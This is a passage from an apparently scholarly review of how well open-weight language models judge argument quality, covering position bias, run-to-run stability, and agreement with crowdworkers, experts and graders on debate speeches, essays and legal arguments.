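Mistral-22B almost certainly based most of its answers on the order of the arguments. By the crowdworkers' labels, the better argument came first about as often as second, so a judge that decided by content should have answered "A" and "B" about equally often. On rhetoric, zero-shot Mistral-22B answered "B" for 91.6% of pairs and "A" for 3.4%. Content can explain only about as many "B" answers as "A" answers, so position explains at least 88% of the total.

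The same reasoning applies to better judges. On logic, few-shot Llama-70B answered "A" 33 percentage points more often than "B", while the crowdworkers' gap was less than 4 points. If the model's gap would have been like theirs when it chose by content, position decided at least 30% of its labels. This estimate is rough, because a model with different standards from the crowdworkers might have preferred the first argument more often based on content. On rhetoric, the model's gap was 5 points.

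The prompt can change the direction of a model's position bias. On rhetoric, Mixtral-8x7B answered "B" for 75% of pairs with the zero-shot prompt and "A" for 95% when the prompt included examples. On logic, Qwen2.5-7B answered "A" for 50% of pairs with the zero-shot prompt, 80% with examples and 21% with the checklist. The arguments and their order were the same for every prompt, so a correction that works with one prompt may not work with another.

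Ocampo and colleagues describe no runs with the order reversed, which would have tested directly for position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used both orders to compare chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Small and low-cost models had the strongest bias. The open-weight Qwen 3 8B had the largest difference, at 19.2 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.2 points.

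On the same scale, the difference on logic is about 17 points for few-shot Llama-70B when ties are left out, about 40 for Command-R-104B with the checklist, about 47 for Mistral-22B with the zero-shot prompt and 2 for the crowdworkers. These values come from one order only and from a different task, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the worst of the twelve judges were far more biased than Qwen 3 8B. In *Reliability without Validity*, models trained to reason before answering also had some position bias. The paper predicted a difference below 5 points for three of them, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that small, at 3.8.

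Newer models differ in how strongly they favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of texts from SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, and counted how often each judge chose the same position both times. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second text both times in 794 cases and the first both times in only 1. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The three large models that Ocampo and colleagues tested nearly always favoured the first argument instead.

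Position matters most when two texts are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). If so, position bias distorts a ranking of competent essays more than a ranking that also includes one-line insults. Scoring texts one at a time may not avoid the bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores as another source of position bias, and tests for it by rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in each place.

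Researchers could partly correct the twelve models' rankings without running the models again. *DIAL* (2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry model can include an effect for the order in which arguments are presented, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons contain enough information to estimate it. For example, if a model tends to prefer the first argument, a win by the second argument would count for more. But this correction can't recover judgments that a model never made, so it would help Command-R-104B more than Mistral-22B.

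A preference for long texts is harder to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone, however many, can't distinguish this preference from a real difference in quality, because a judge that favors length makes the same choices as one that finds the longer texts better. The paper found a strong preference for length in cheap judges and none in the leading models, so this bias too needs a separate test for each judge.

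### Repeatability across runs

Mistral-22B with the few-shot prompt changed its label at least once across the three runs on 65% of pairs. It gave two different labels to 57% of pairs and all three possible labels to 7.75%. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the models' labels are stable, with at most 7.75% of pairs getting different labels, but they count only the pairs that got all three.

Krippendorff's alpha between the runs ranged from 0.11, for Mistral-22B with the checklist, to 1.00. The table compares repeatability with the study's rank correlations.

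| Model and prompt | Same label in all three runs | Alpha between runs | Spearman's rho with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 100% | 1.00 | 0.477 |
| Mistral-7B, few-shot | 100% | 1.00 | 0.082 |
| Olmo2-7B, few-shot | 100% | 1.00 | −0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 91% | 0.90 | 0.466 |
| Command-R-104B, zero-shot | 76% | 0.67 | 0.362 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, few-shot | 47% | 0.39 | 0.273 |
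| Mistral-22B, few-shot | 35% | 0.16 | −0.053 |

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Olmo2-7B, for example, almost always answered "B". A less consistent judge can also be more accurate. Adding examples lowered Mixtral-8x22B's alpha from 0.63 to 0.39 but raised its correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.227 to 0.273.

The perfect stability scores are suspicious. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, all three runs produced identical labels for all 13,952 pairs on all three dimensions. Ocampo and colleagues used a temperature of 1. At that setting, even a model with a 99.9% chance of producing its most likely label on every pair would be expected to produce different labels across the three runs on about 42 pairs per dimension.

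Another six combinations repeated all their answers on two dimensions but not on the third. The paper gives only averages and standard deviations across the three dimensions, but in these six cases the standard deviation of the number of changed pairs is √3 times the average. Three non-negative numbers can have that ratio only if two of them are zero. For few-shot Olmo2-32B, the numbers must be 0, 0 and 7,926. Ocampo and colleagues chose the examples in this prompt separately for each dimension, but it is still hard to see why a model would repeat every answer on two dimensions and change 57% of its answers on the third, when the pairs were the same.

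A fixed random seed could explain this. Software generates its "random" choices from a number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same choices. Ocampo and colleagues ran the models with vLLM, a program for running language models. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the newer version of its engine sets the seed to 0 unless the user chooses another, so results stay the same from run to run even above temperature 0. The older version sets no seed. According to the same page, vLLM guarantees exact repetition only with extra settings and on the same hardware and software version, which might be why some runs differed. The paper gives neither the seed nor the version of vLLM, so this explanation is unconfirmed too.

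If the seed was fixed, the three runs were in effect one run, and we can learn little from the study about how stable these models are. We could not conclude that small models are generally the most stable, because their perfect scores would come from the software. Whatever the cause, the majority vote made no difference in the 17 combinations where all the runs were identical.

Running the models with different seeds would measure their randomness properly. Rewording the prompt would be a harder test, since *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* describes judges whose verdicts change with paraphrasing as well as between runs. If computing time is limited, two runs, one in each order, would be better than three in the same order, because they would take a third less time and show directly which verdicts depend on position.

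## Do models agree with trained experts?

The best models agree moderately well with trained experts about argument quality, but most published figures are for closed models. Among newer open-weight models, Qwen3-32B reproduced expert ratings of debate arguments about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Results on expert-rated arguments are scarce for other recent families, such as Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

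### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2

In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, rate the Dagstuhl texts on all fifteen dimensions, one dimension per prompt. Both models are now obsolete, but later studies still use these results as a baseline. Krippendorff's alpha between model and human ratings was highest, at 0.71, for PaLM 2 on appropriateness and global relevance. The study included no open-weight model because Llama 2 had failed in the pilot.

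The 0.71 is high partly because the team counted only arguments that all three human raters had scored the same. Suppose 50 of 100 arguments are so clear that every rater, human or model, gives the same score, and on the other 50 each rater picks one of two scores at random. The model would match any one expert on about 75 of the 100. Three experts would all agree on the 50 clear arguments and, by chance, on about a quarter of the others. On the arguments where they agree, the model would match them 90% of the time, although its judgment is no better. A fourth expert's agreement would also rise from 75% to 90%.

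This also means that 0.71 is not comparable with the experts' overall alpha of 0.40, because the experts agree perfectly on the unanimous arguments by definition. The selection removed the most arguments for appropriateness and global relevance, on which the experts were unanimous for only 53 and 66 of the 304 arguments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that newer models are affected too. Its results for Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b and two other open-weight models differed significantly between items on which human coders agreed and those on which they disagreed.

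A second analysis by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues avoids the selection. When they added one PaLM 2 rating to the three experts' ratings of each argument, alpha fell from 0.40 to 0.37. One GPT-3.5 rating lowered it to 0.32 or 0.30, depending on the prompt. Alpha is roughly an average over pairs of raters, and a fourth rater adds three new pairs to the experts' three, so the drops imply an alpha of roughly 0.3 between PaLM 2 and an individual expert, and roughly 0.2 for GPT-3.5. Adding five PaLM 2 ratings raised alpha to 0.50, but the near-perfect agreement between PaLM 2's own runs inflates that figure.

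### Fifteen ratings from one prompt

In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024) gave the model the definitions of all fifteen dimensions in one prompt and had it rate a text on all of them at once. The order of the dimensions changed the results substantially, so they also averaged the scores from three different orders. The table shows alpha with the Dagstuhl experts. The "one at a time" columns show Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' earlier results for only one of their prompts, which is why 0.71 does not appear.

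| Dimension | Crowdworkers | GPT-3.5, one at a time | PaLM 2, one at a time | GPT-3.5, all together | GPT-4o, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.27 | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Local acceptability | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Local relevance | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.18 | −0.40 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
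| Credibility | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Appropriateness | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Arrangement | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Global acceptability | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Global relevance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
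| Global sufficiency | −0.17 | −0.27 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o agreed with the experts more closely than crowdworkers did on eleven of the fifteen dimensions. Crowdworkers were closer to the experts on local acceptability, clarity, arrangement and global relevance.

The table does not show that one long prompt is better than fifteen short ones. With the long prompt and a single order of dimensions, GPT-3.5's average alpha was 0.18, lower than the 0.25 it got one dimension at a time. Averaging over three orders raised it to 0.34. Dhole and colleagues tested GPT-4o only with the long prompt, so its lead may come from the model rather than the prompt. The older figures also benefit from covering only unanimous arguments, and Dhole and colleagues do not describe restricting theirs in this way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for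 example, still uses the single-prompt design, requiring the judge to work through all fifteen dimensions before it picks the better of two moral arguments.

GPT-4o's alpha on global sufficiency is 0.53, far above the experts' 0.17 with one another. Suppose each expert's score is a shared judgment plus independent noise. A model that reproduced the shared judgment exactly would correlate at only √0.17, or about 0.41, with a single expert, and at about 0.62 with the average of three experts. The published figures therefore probably compare the model with a combined expert score. If so, they don't show that GPT-4o agrees with an expert better than another expert would.

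No open-weight model appears in this comparison. Dhole and colleagues tried Phi-3 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters as judges of arguments that came with source documents, but the models' answers had missing values or broken formatting. Llama-3.1-70B appears only in a test of whether judges notice irrelevant sources.

For the arguments with sources, GPT-4o's alpha with human annotators on quality was 0.18 when it judged quality alone. The alpha rose to 0.43 when the prompt also asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each source was and how well the sources supported the argument.

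### Ten open-weight models in ArgBench

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of open-weight models. It tested ten of them and GPT-4.1 on 46 argumentation tasks, nine of which concern quality. In three of the nine, the model says which of two texts is better. In two, it rates an argument. In one, it rates how controversial a post is, and in another, how reasonable a post is. In the last two, it judges whether a claim needs revising and what is wrong with it.

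The table shows macro F1, averaged over the nine quality tasks. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.407 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.383 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
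| Mistral-7B | 0.360 | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-7.6B | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.358 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Mistral-22B | 0.335 | 0.311 | 0.353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.394 | 0.422 | 0.430 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.332 | 0.390 | 0.356 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.440 | 0.477 | 0.436 |

These scores are poor. Guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two labels, 0.33 with three and 0.17 with six. Five of the tasks have two labels, three have three and one has six, so guessing would average about 0.41 across the nine. Only five of the thirty open-weight scores are clearly above that, all of them from Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1's best score is only about 0.04 higher than the best of these.

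Models can do worse than guessing by overusing one label. Mistral-22B answered "better", meaning that the first text was better, for 89% of pairs with the zero-shot prompt and 93% with examples. A program that always answered "better" would get 0.33 on an evenly split task. In the crowd-based study by Ocampo and colleagues, the same model nearly always chose the second text, so the bias may depend on the wording of the labels as well as on position.

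Only one of the nine tasks uses the Dagstuhl experts' ratings. The model gets an argument, a quality and its definition, and answers low, average or high.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22B | 0.343 | 0.255 | 0.360 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.467 | 0.502 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.414 | 0.433 | 0.360 |

Qwen3-32B with examples did as well as GPT-4.1, a closed model that scored 0.504 on this task, and beat Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Mistral-22B did no better than guessing. A gap of 0.07 would normally be fairly reliable on a test with 1,000 ratings, but these ratings probably come from only a few of the 16 debate topics. Even after training on experts' ratings of other topics, the best open-weight model reached only 0.562. Some of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement among the experts, which no model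 could predict.

The chain-of-thought results for Qwen3-32B provide little evidence about reasoning, because the apparent benefit came largely from random answers. The model could write at most 300 tokens (word fragments), and on 76% of the quality questions it reached that limit before giving an answer. In those cases, Ajjour and colleagues assigned a random label. This lowered the model's score on the expert ratings, where it had been doing better than chance, but raised its average over the nine tasks from 0.394 to 0.430. On the task of spotting claims that need revision, its score rose from 0.270 to 0.484, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

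### Closer to one another than to experts

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) had twelve models judge replies to hateful posts, and found that they agreed with each other far more than with experts. When OLMo 2 32B compared the coherence of two replies, its kappa was 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.214 with the experts. Its average agreement was 0.717 with large models, 0.477 with medium ones and 0.440 with small ones. Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had shown the same gap with crowdworkers, and the expert results make it less likely that the cause was hurried crowdworkers missing things the models detected.

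When scoring replies one at a time, many of the models gave every reply the same score, so their agreement with any other rater was zero.

Qwen3 has also agreed well with experts on a related task. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate the sentencing factors that a small model had extracted from each of 200 cases. Qwen3-32B's ratings correlated with theirs more closely than those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The paper suggests that GPT-4o did worse because it was trained on fewer Chinese legal texts. Extracting facts from a case is different from arguing from them, but the result shows that a closed model is not always the better judge in a specialised field.

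### Open-weight judges and law graduates

Suttle and Lillis tested judges on legal arguments, using 15 cases that had divided appeal courts in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four closed models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Each judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and decided the case. Because every advocate argued both sides of every case, an advocate that won much more than half the time must have been more persuasive.

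The open-weight judges and both law graduates preferred the same advocate, GPT-5.1. But the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons when one graduate judged and 49% when the other did, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

This is weak evidence of whether the models agree with the graduates. The graduates compared two arguments for the same side and predicted which would persuade a judge, while the models decided cases after reading both sides. Suttle and Lillis compare the results only by advocate, and the graduates hardly agreed with each other on individual pairs. Giving the graduates' 180 pairs to the open-weight judges would test agreement more directly.

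The judges' other results show why preferring the stronger advocate isn't enough. The table covers the eight open-weight set-ups, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for comparison. The second column shows how often the strongest advocate beat the weakest when the advocates worked only from the facts of the case. The third shows how often the verdict changed when the two sides swapped places. The last shows how often a judge abandoned its initial decision after reading a single argument for the other side.

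| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Verdict changed with order | Changed its mind after one argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 78% | 20% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 71% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 71% | 28% | 81% |
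| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the four smallest set-ups favoured the stronger advocate about equally often, but probably for different reasons. Claude usually kept its own view of a case, whereas almost any one-sided argument could change the small models' views. When the small models were given two arguments, the order often decided the result. DeepSeek 3.1 was better at telling the advocates apart, but if one advocate wins 90% of the time, the judge is deciding cases largely on the quality of the advocacy. This is a serious fault in a court but matters much less in a tool for ranking arguments.

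The judges may have rated GPT-4o so low partly because of the type of argument it used. It argued mainly from the purpose of a law in 66% of its submissions. GPT-5.1 did so in 36%, and relied on the law's wording almost as often. Across all judges, submissions that relied mainly on wording won more often, although Magistral Small and Qwen3-8B without reasoning showed no such preference. Suttle and Lillis caution, however, that advocates may turn to purpose when their case is weak. The argument labels are also rough, because a model assigned them and matched the human-based label for the main argument only half the time.

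All four Qwen3 set-ups also favoured the side that made more separate points, which won 55% to 59% of the time. This preference can't explain GPT-4o's low rating, since GPT-4o made about as many points per submission as GPT-5.1 (3.7 and 3.8).

### Is sufficiency the hardest quality to judge?

Sufficiency looked like the weak spot in 2024. GPT-3.5's alpha with the experts was −0.40 on local sufficiency (enough support) and −0.27 on global sufficiency (answering objections). Crowdworkers also did poorly, with alphas of 0.18 and −0.17. Sufficiency is harder to judge than clarity or tone because the reader has to think of what is missing from the text, not just assess what is there.

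The pattern did not hold for better models. PaLM 2 scored 0.47 and 0.46 on the two kinds of sufficiency, slightly above its average of 0.42. Of the fifteen dimensions, GPT-4o had its highest alpha on local sufficiency and its lowest on global relevance, the dimension on which GPT-3.5 had done best.

GPT-3.5's negative alpha values may also have more to do with how high its scores were than with how well it recognised sufficient support. The experts gave most texts the lowest score for answering objections, while GPT-3.5, when given the experts' definitions, leaned strongly towards "medium". This difference can make alpha negative even when a model ranks the texts as the experts do. A rank correlation or a pairwise test would show whether GPT-3.5 scored poorly supported arguments higher than well-supported ones.

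Effectiveness was arguably as hard as any dimension for the older judges, with an alpha of 0.13 for crowdworkers, 0.20 for PaLM 2 and −0.22 for GPT-3.5. PaLM 2 also did much worse on cogency (0.13) than on any of cogency's three parts (0.47 to 0.59), so it may have had more trouble combining the parts into one verdict than judging each of them. GPT-4o did not show this problem, scoring 0.47 on both cogency and effectiveness.

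Logic can still be a weak point for GPT-4o in expert fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had it mark model-written answers to a Polish legal exam, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in the prompt. GPT-4o gave higher marks than the examining committee throughout, especially for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic, where it overlooked many weaknesses the committee had pointed out.

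Nobody yet knows which of the fifteen quality dimensions is hardest for open-weight models, because Ajjour and colleagues combine them all into one score. Separating their results by dimension would be simple, but the 1,000 test ratings would leave only about 67 per dimension. A model's accuracy on each dimension would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a failure as large as GPT-3.5's on sufficiency but too large to detect the smaller differences between most dimensions.

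## Does the agreement hold for speeches, essays and other long texts?

Some open-weight models ranked long debate speeches fairly close to how people ranked them, and closer than they did for short debate arguments. The speeches were probably easier to rank because their quality varied so widely, from speeches by expert debaters to nearly incoherent text from a 2019 language model. But the scores the models gave often differed a lot from people's. Agreement on students' essays was moderate at best. On legal reasoning, the human raters agreed with each other so little that the models' agreement with them is hard to measure.

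### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, in which 23 models rated 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The speeches averaged 614 words. Of these, 152 were transcripts of speeches by expert debaters. The other 479 came from Project Debater, a system that IBM built to debate people, and from simpler programs that wrote speeches with GPT-2 or combined arguments by other writers.

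Human raters read each speech and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for supporting the topic. The models got nearly the same instructions, including the topic. This is a fairer comparison than the one by Ocampo and colleagues, whose models and crowdworkers answered differently worded questions.

Fifteen crowdworkers rated each speech, so the results don't show agreement with experts. An earlier version of the paper called the raters "experienced", but the published version calls them crowd annotators.

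The table shows how closely some models' scores matched the ranking by the crowd's average scores. Tau-c is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, which are common when a judge has only five possible scores to choose from.

| Judge | Weights | Tau-c with the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open | 0.61 |
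| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open | 0.53 |
| o3 | Closed | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Closed | 0.38 |

A tau-c of 0.62 means that Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the crowd on at least 81% of the pairs of speeches that neither ranked as tied. On short arguments, the figure for the best model in the study by Ocampo and colleagues was about 66%. The four models that appear in both studies all did better on speeches, with taus from 0.38 to 0.62, compared with 0.18 to 0.33 on short arguments. The two studies use different versions of tau, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

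Larger models did much better, but only up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, tau-c rose by 0.23 between 7 and 32 billion parameters and by only 0.01 between 32 and 72 billion. Models below 7 billion parameters did consistently badly, and some of them often failed to give a readable score. The best open-weight model was only 0.04 behind the best closed one, even though Sternlicht and colleagues ran all open-weight models above 8 billion parameters in a compressed form that may have made them slightly worse.

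Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models a little and made some of the smaller ones worse. Combining the 15 judges whose tau-c was above 0.5 gave a tau-c of 0.66, no better than GPT-4.1 alone.

### A similar order but different scores

Several of these judges ranked texts well but scored them wrongly. Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement on scores with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Pairs of crowdworkers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches agreed at 0.24 on average. When the team replaced one member of each pair with a model, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the remaining person more than the original partner had, which is a respectable result, although an agreement of 0.24 is easy to exceed.

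Ranking the judges by kappa also gives a different order. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model ranked the speeches far better (tau-c of 0.59 against 0.40). Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had higher kappas than GPT-4o, whose tau-c was 0.65. The stronger models tended to give lower scores than people did, which lowers kappa but doesn't change the ranking. Kappa is therefore the wrong measure for choosing a model to pick the best speeches, but it matters when the scores themselves need to be close to those people would give.

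The strong models marked some kinds of speech down more than others. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters' speeches an average of about 4, close to the crowd's average. It gave GPT-2's speeches an average of about 1.5, nearly two points below the crowd's. The gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments. Adding a fixed amount to all the model's scores would therefore make the experts' scores too high. A better correction would compress the range of the model's scores, and fitting it would require some human ratings.

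The crowd may have scored the worst speeches too high. For example, one GPT-2 speech in favour of a higher fuel tax recommends action "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel", which seems to merit a score of about 1 or 2.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging over many people smooths out extreme scores. That is true for individual speeches, but it can't explain the gap for a whole group of speeches, because the group's mean is the same whether or not the ratings are first averaged by speech. A better explanation would be that crowdworkers gave a 4 to almost any speech that was fluent and on topic. The models' low scores may be more accurate than the crowd's higher ones.

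In the same study, Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and gave them to five of the best judges, all of which scored them above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches. GPT-4.1's speeches may really be better, but the judges may instead have rewarded their layout, because GPT-4.1 writes in tidy paragraphs with a clear opening and summary, whereas the experts' speeches are transcripts of people talking. Even a validated judge that can tell GPT-2's speeches from an expert debater's may not be able to rank two good speeches.

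### Why longer texts can be easier to rank

A longer text gives a judge more evidence but also more to weigh. A 600-word speech may have three arguments, one of them weak, and the judge has to decide how much the weak one matters. The speech also has an overall structure, which a two-sentence argument barely has. These differences could raise or lower agreement, and none of these studies tested the effect of length separately, for example by having judges rate both whole speeches and their individual arguments.

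The range of quality among the texts probably matters more. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a text plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the quality of the texts also has a standard deviation of one point, the scores will correlate with it at 0.71. If the texts are more alike, with a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger.

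The speeches varied widely in quality. When Sternlicht and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the eight sources of speeches, the averages from five strong judges correlated with the crowd's at 0.85 to 0.92. Much of the agreement on individual speeches could therefore come from telling good sources from bad ones. Recalculating tau-c for the 152 expert speeches alone would show how much agreement remains without the differences between sources. The data are public, so this would take little work, and I would trust the result more than the headline figures as a guide to how well the models judge competent writing.

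Better human rankings are a less likely explanation. If *r* is the agreement between two raters, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is roughly

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.24 and 15 raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.83. Its square root, 0.91, is about the highest correlation a perfect judge could have with that average. So 15 people who agree poorly can still produce a reliable ranking. But the ranking of short arguments, with about 22 comparisons for each, was probably almost as reliable, so noise in the human labels can't explain much of the difference between the two studies. The clearer question and the stated topic may explain some of it.

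Researchers also tend to use better-trained raters for long or specialised texts, though they didn't for the speeches. Training can make the human scores more meaningful, but trained raters can still disagree, as they did in the legal study below.

### School essays, one trait at a time

Essays by students of the same age on the same question differ less from one another than the speeches did. Small open-weight models matched the human scores for such essays only moderately well. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) used 1,783 essays in which eighth-grade students argued about the effects of computers on people. Human graders had scored each essay from 1 to 6 on five traits. The team grouped these scores into three grades (weak, fair and strong) and tested the models on 357 of the essays.

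Each prompt defined one trait, described the three grades and included an example essay for each. The model had to output a justification and a confidence level with its grade. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so grading a strong essay as weak counts four times as much as grading it as fair.

| Trait | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-3 12B | Ministral-3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 | BigBird (trained) |
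|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and content | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Organization | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Conventions (spelling, grammar) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Ministral-3 8B runs on an ordinary computer and is the only one of the three open-weight models trained to reason before answering. It did about as well as the closed GPT-5.1 on content, organization and conventions, and beat GPT-4o-mini on every trait except sentence fluency.

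Still, saying that Ministral does "about as well as GPT-5.1" slightly overstates its performance. GPT-5.1 averages 0.38 over the five traits, and Ministral averages 0.34. Favero and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only on sentence fluency, but they compared three runs of each model, and Ministral's kappa varied a lot from run to run (with a standard deviation of 0.09 on content and on word choice). With so few runs, even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance.

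BigBird is an older kind of language model that can process long texts but does not generate text. Favero and colleagues trained it on 1,069 of the essays, and it beat every other model on every trait. It had the advantage of learning from hundreds of scores on the same essay question, so its scores could reflect these graders' habits. A school with no graded essays on a new question could not train it this way.

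Sentence fluency was the hardest trait for Ministral and, by a small margin, for BigBird, while conventions was the hardest for GPT-5.1. Favero and colleagues argue that the low agreement on style reflects the ambiguity of these traits, which people also find hard to score consistently. That may be true of fluency, but it doesn't fit word choice, where Ministral reached only 0.29 but BigBird reached 0.61, its best result on any trait. The human scores for word choice must therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn, even if that pattern partly reflects something simple, such as a general impression of the essay.

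Of the five traits, ideas and content is the closest to argument quality, since it includes how well the writer supports the ideas. Organization overlaps with arrangement in the taxonomy of argument quality. The other three traits are mainly about writing. Ministral's two best results were on the two traits most relevant to argument quality, which is encouraging, but a kappa of 0.46 still leaves plenty of disagreement.

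Gemma-3 12B again shows that a judge can often agree with human graders without much skill. On every trait, it had a higher weighted F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives common grades more weight) than Llama but a lower kappa. It probably gave the most common grade to too many essays.

The models' confidence scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1, so a teacher could not have relied on them to separate sure grades from guesses.

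Favero and colleagues tested only direct grading. Pairwise comparison might help, as it did when Shibata and Miyamura used Llama-3.1 8B on school essays.

### Thirty-five counterarguments

In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.33 with a teacher for five of six models and 0.17 for the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick. These figures seem to come from comparing only six averages, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the models' assessments generally align with human ones.

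The texts were counterarguments of at least 300 words by master's students in Sweden. Each student had a chatbot argue for a thesis, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language, and then wrote a reply without AI help. Thirty-six students took part, and the team dropped one reply after its author admitted that AI had written it. A teacher, who is also one of the paper's authors, scored the remaining 35 from 1 to 5 on six criteria, as did two fellow students for each reply. Two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, have open weights. These are their average scores and the teacher's:

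| Criterion | Teacher | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 4.94 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Logic | 4.31 | 4.63 | 4.89 |
| Content | 3.80 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Style | 4.06 | 4.60 | 4.83 |
| Correctness | 4.11 | 4.66 | 4.77 |
| References | 3.97 | 4.26 | 4.49 |

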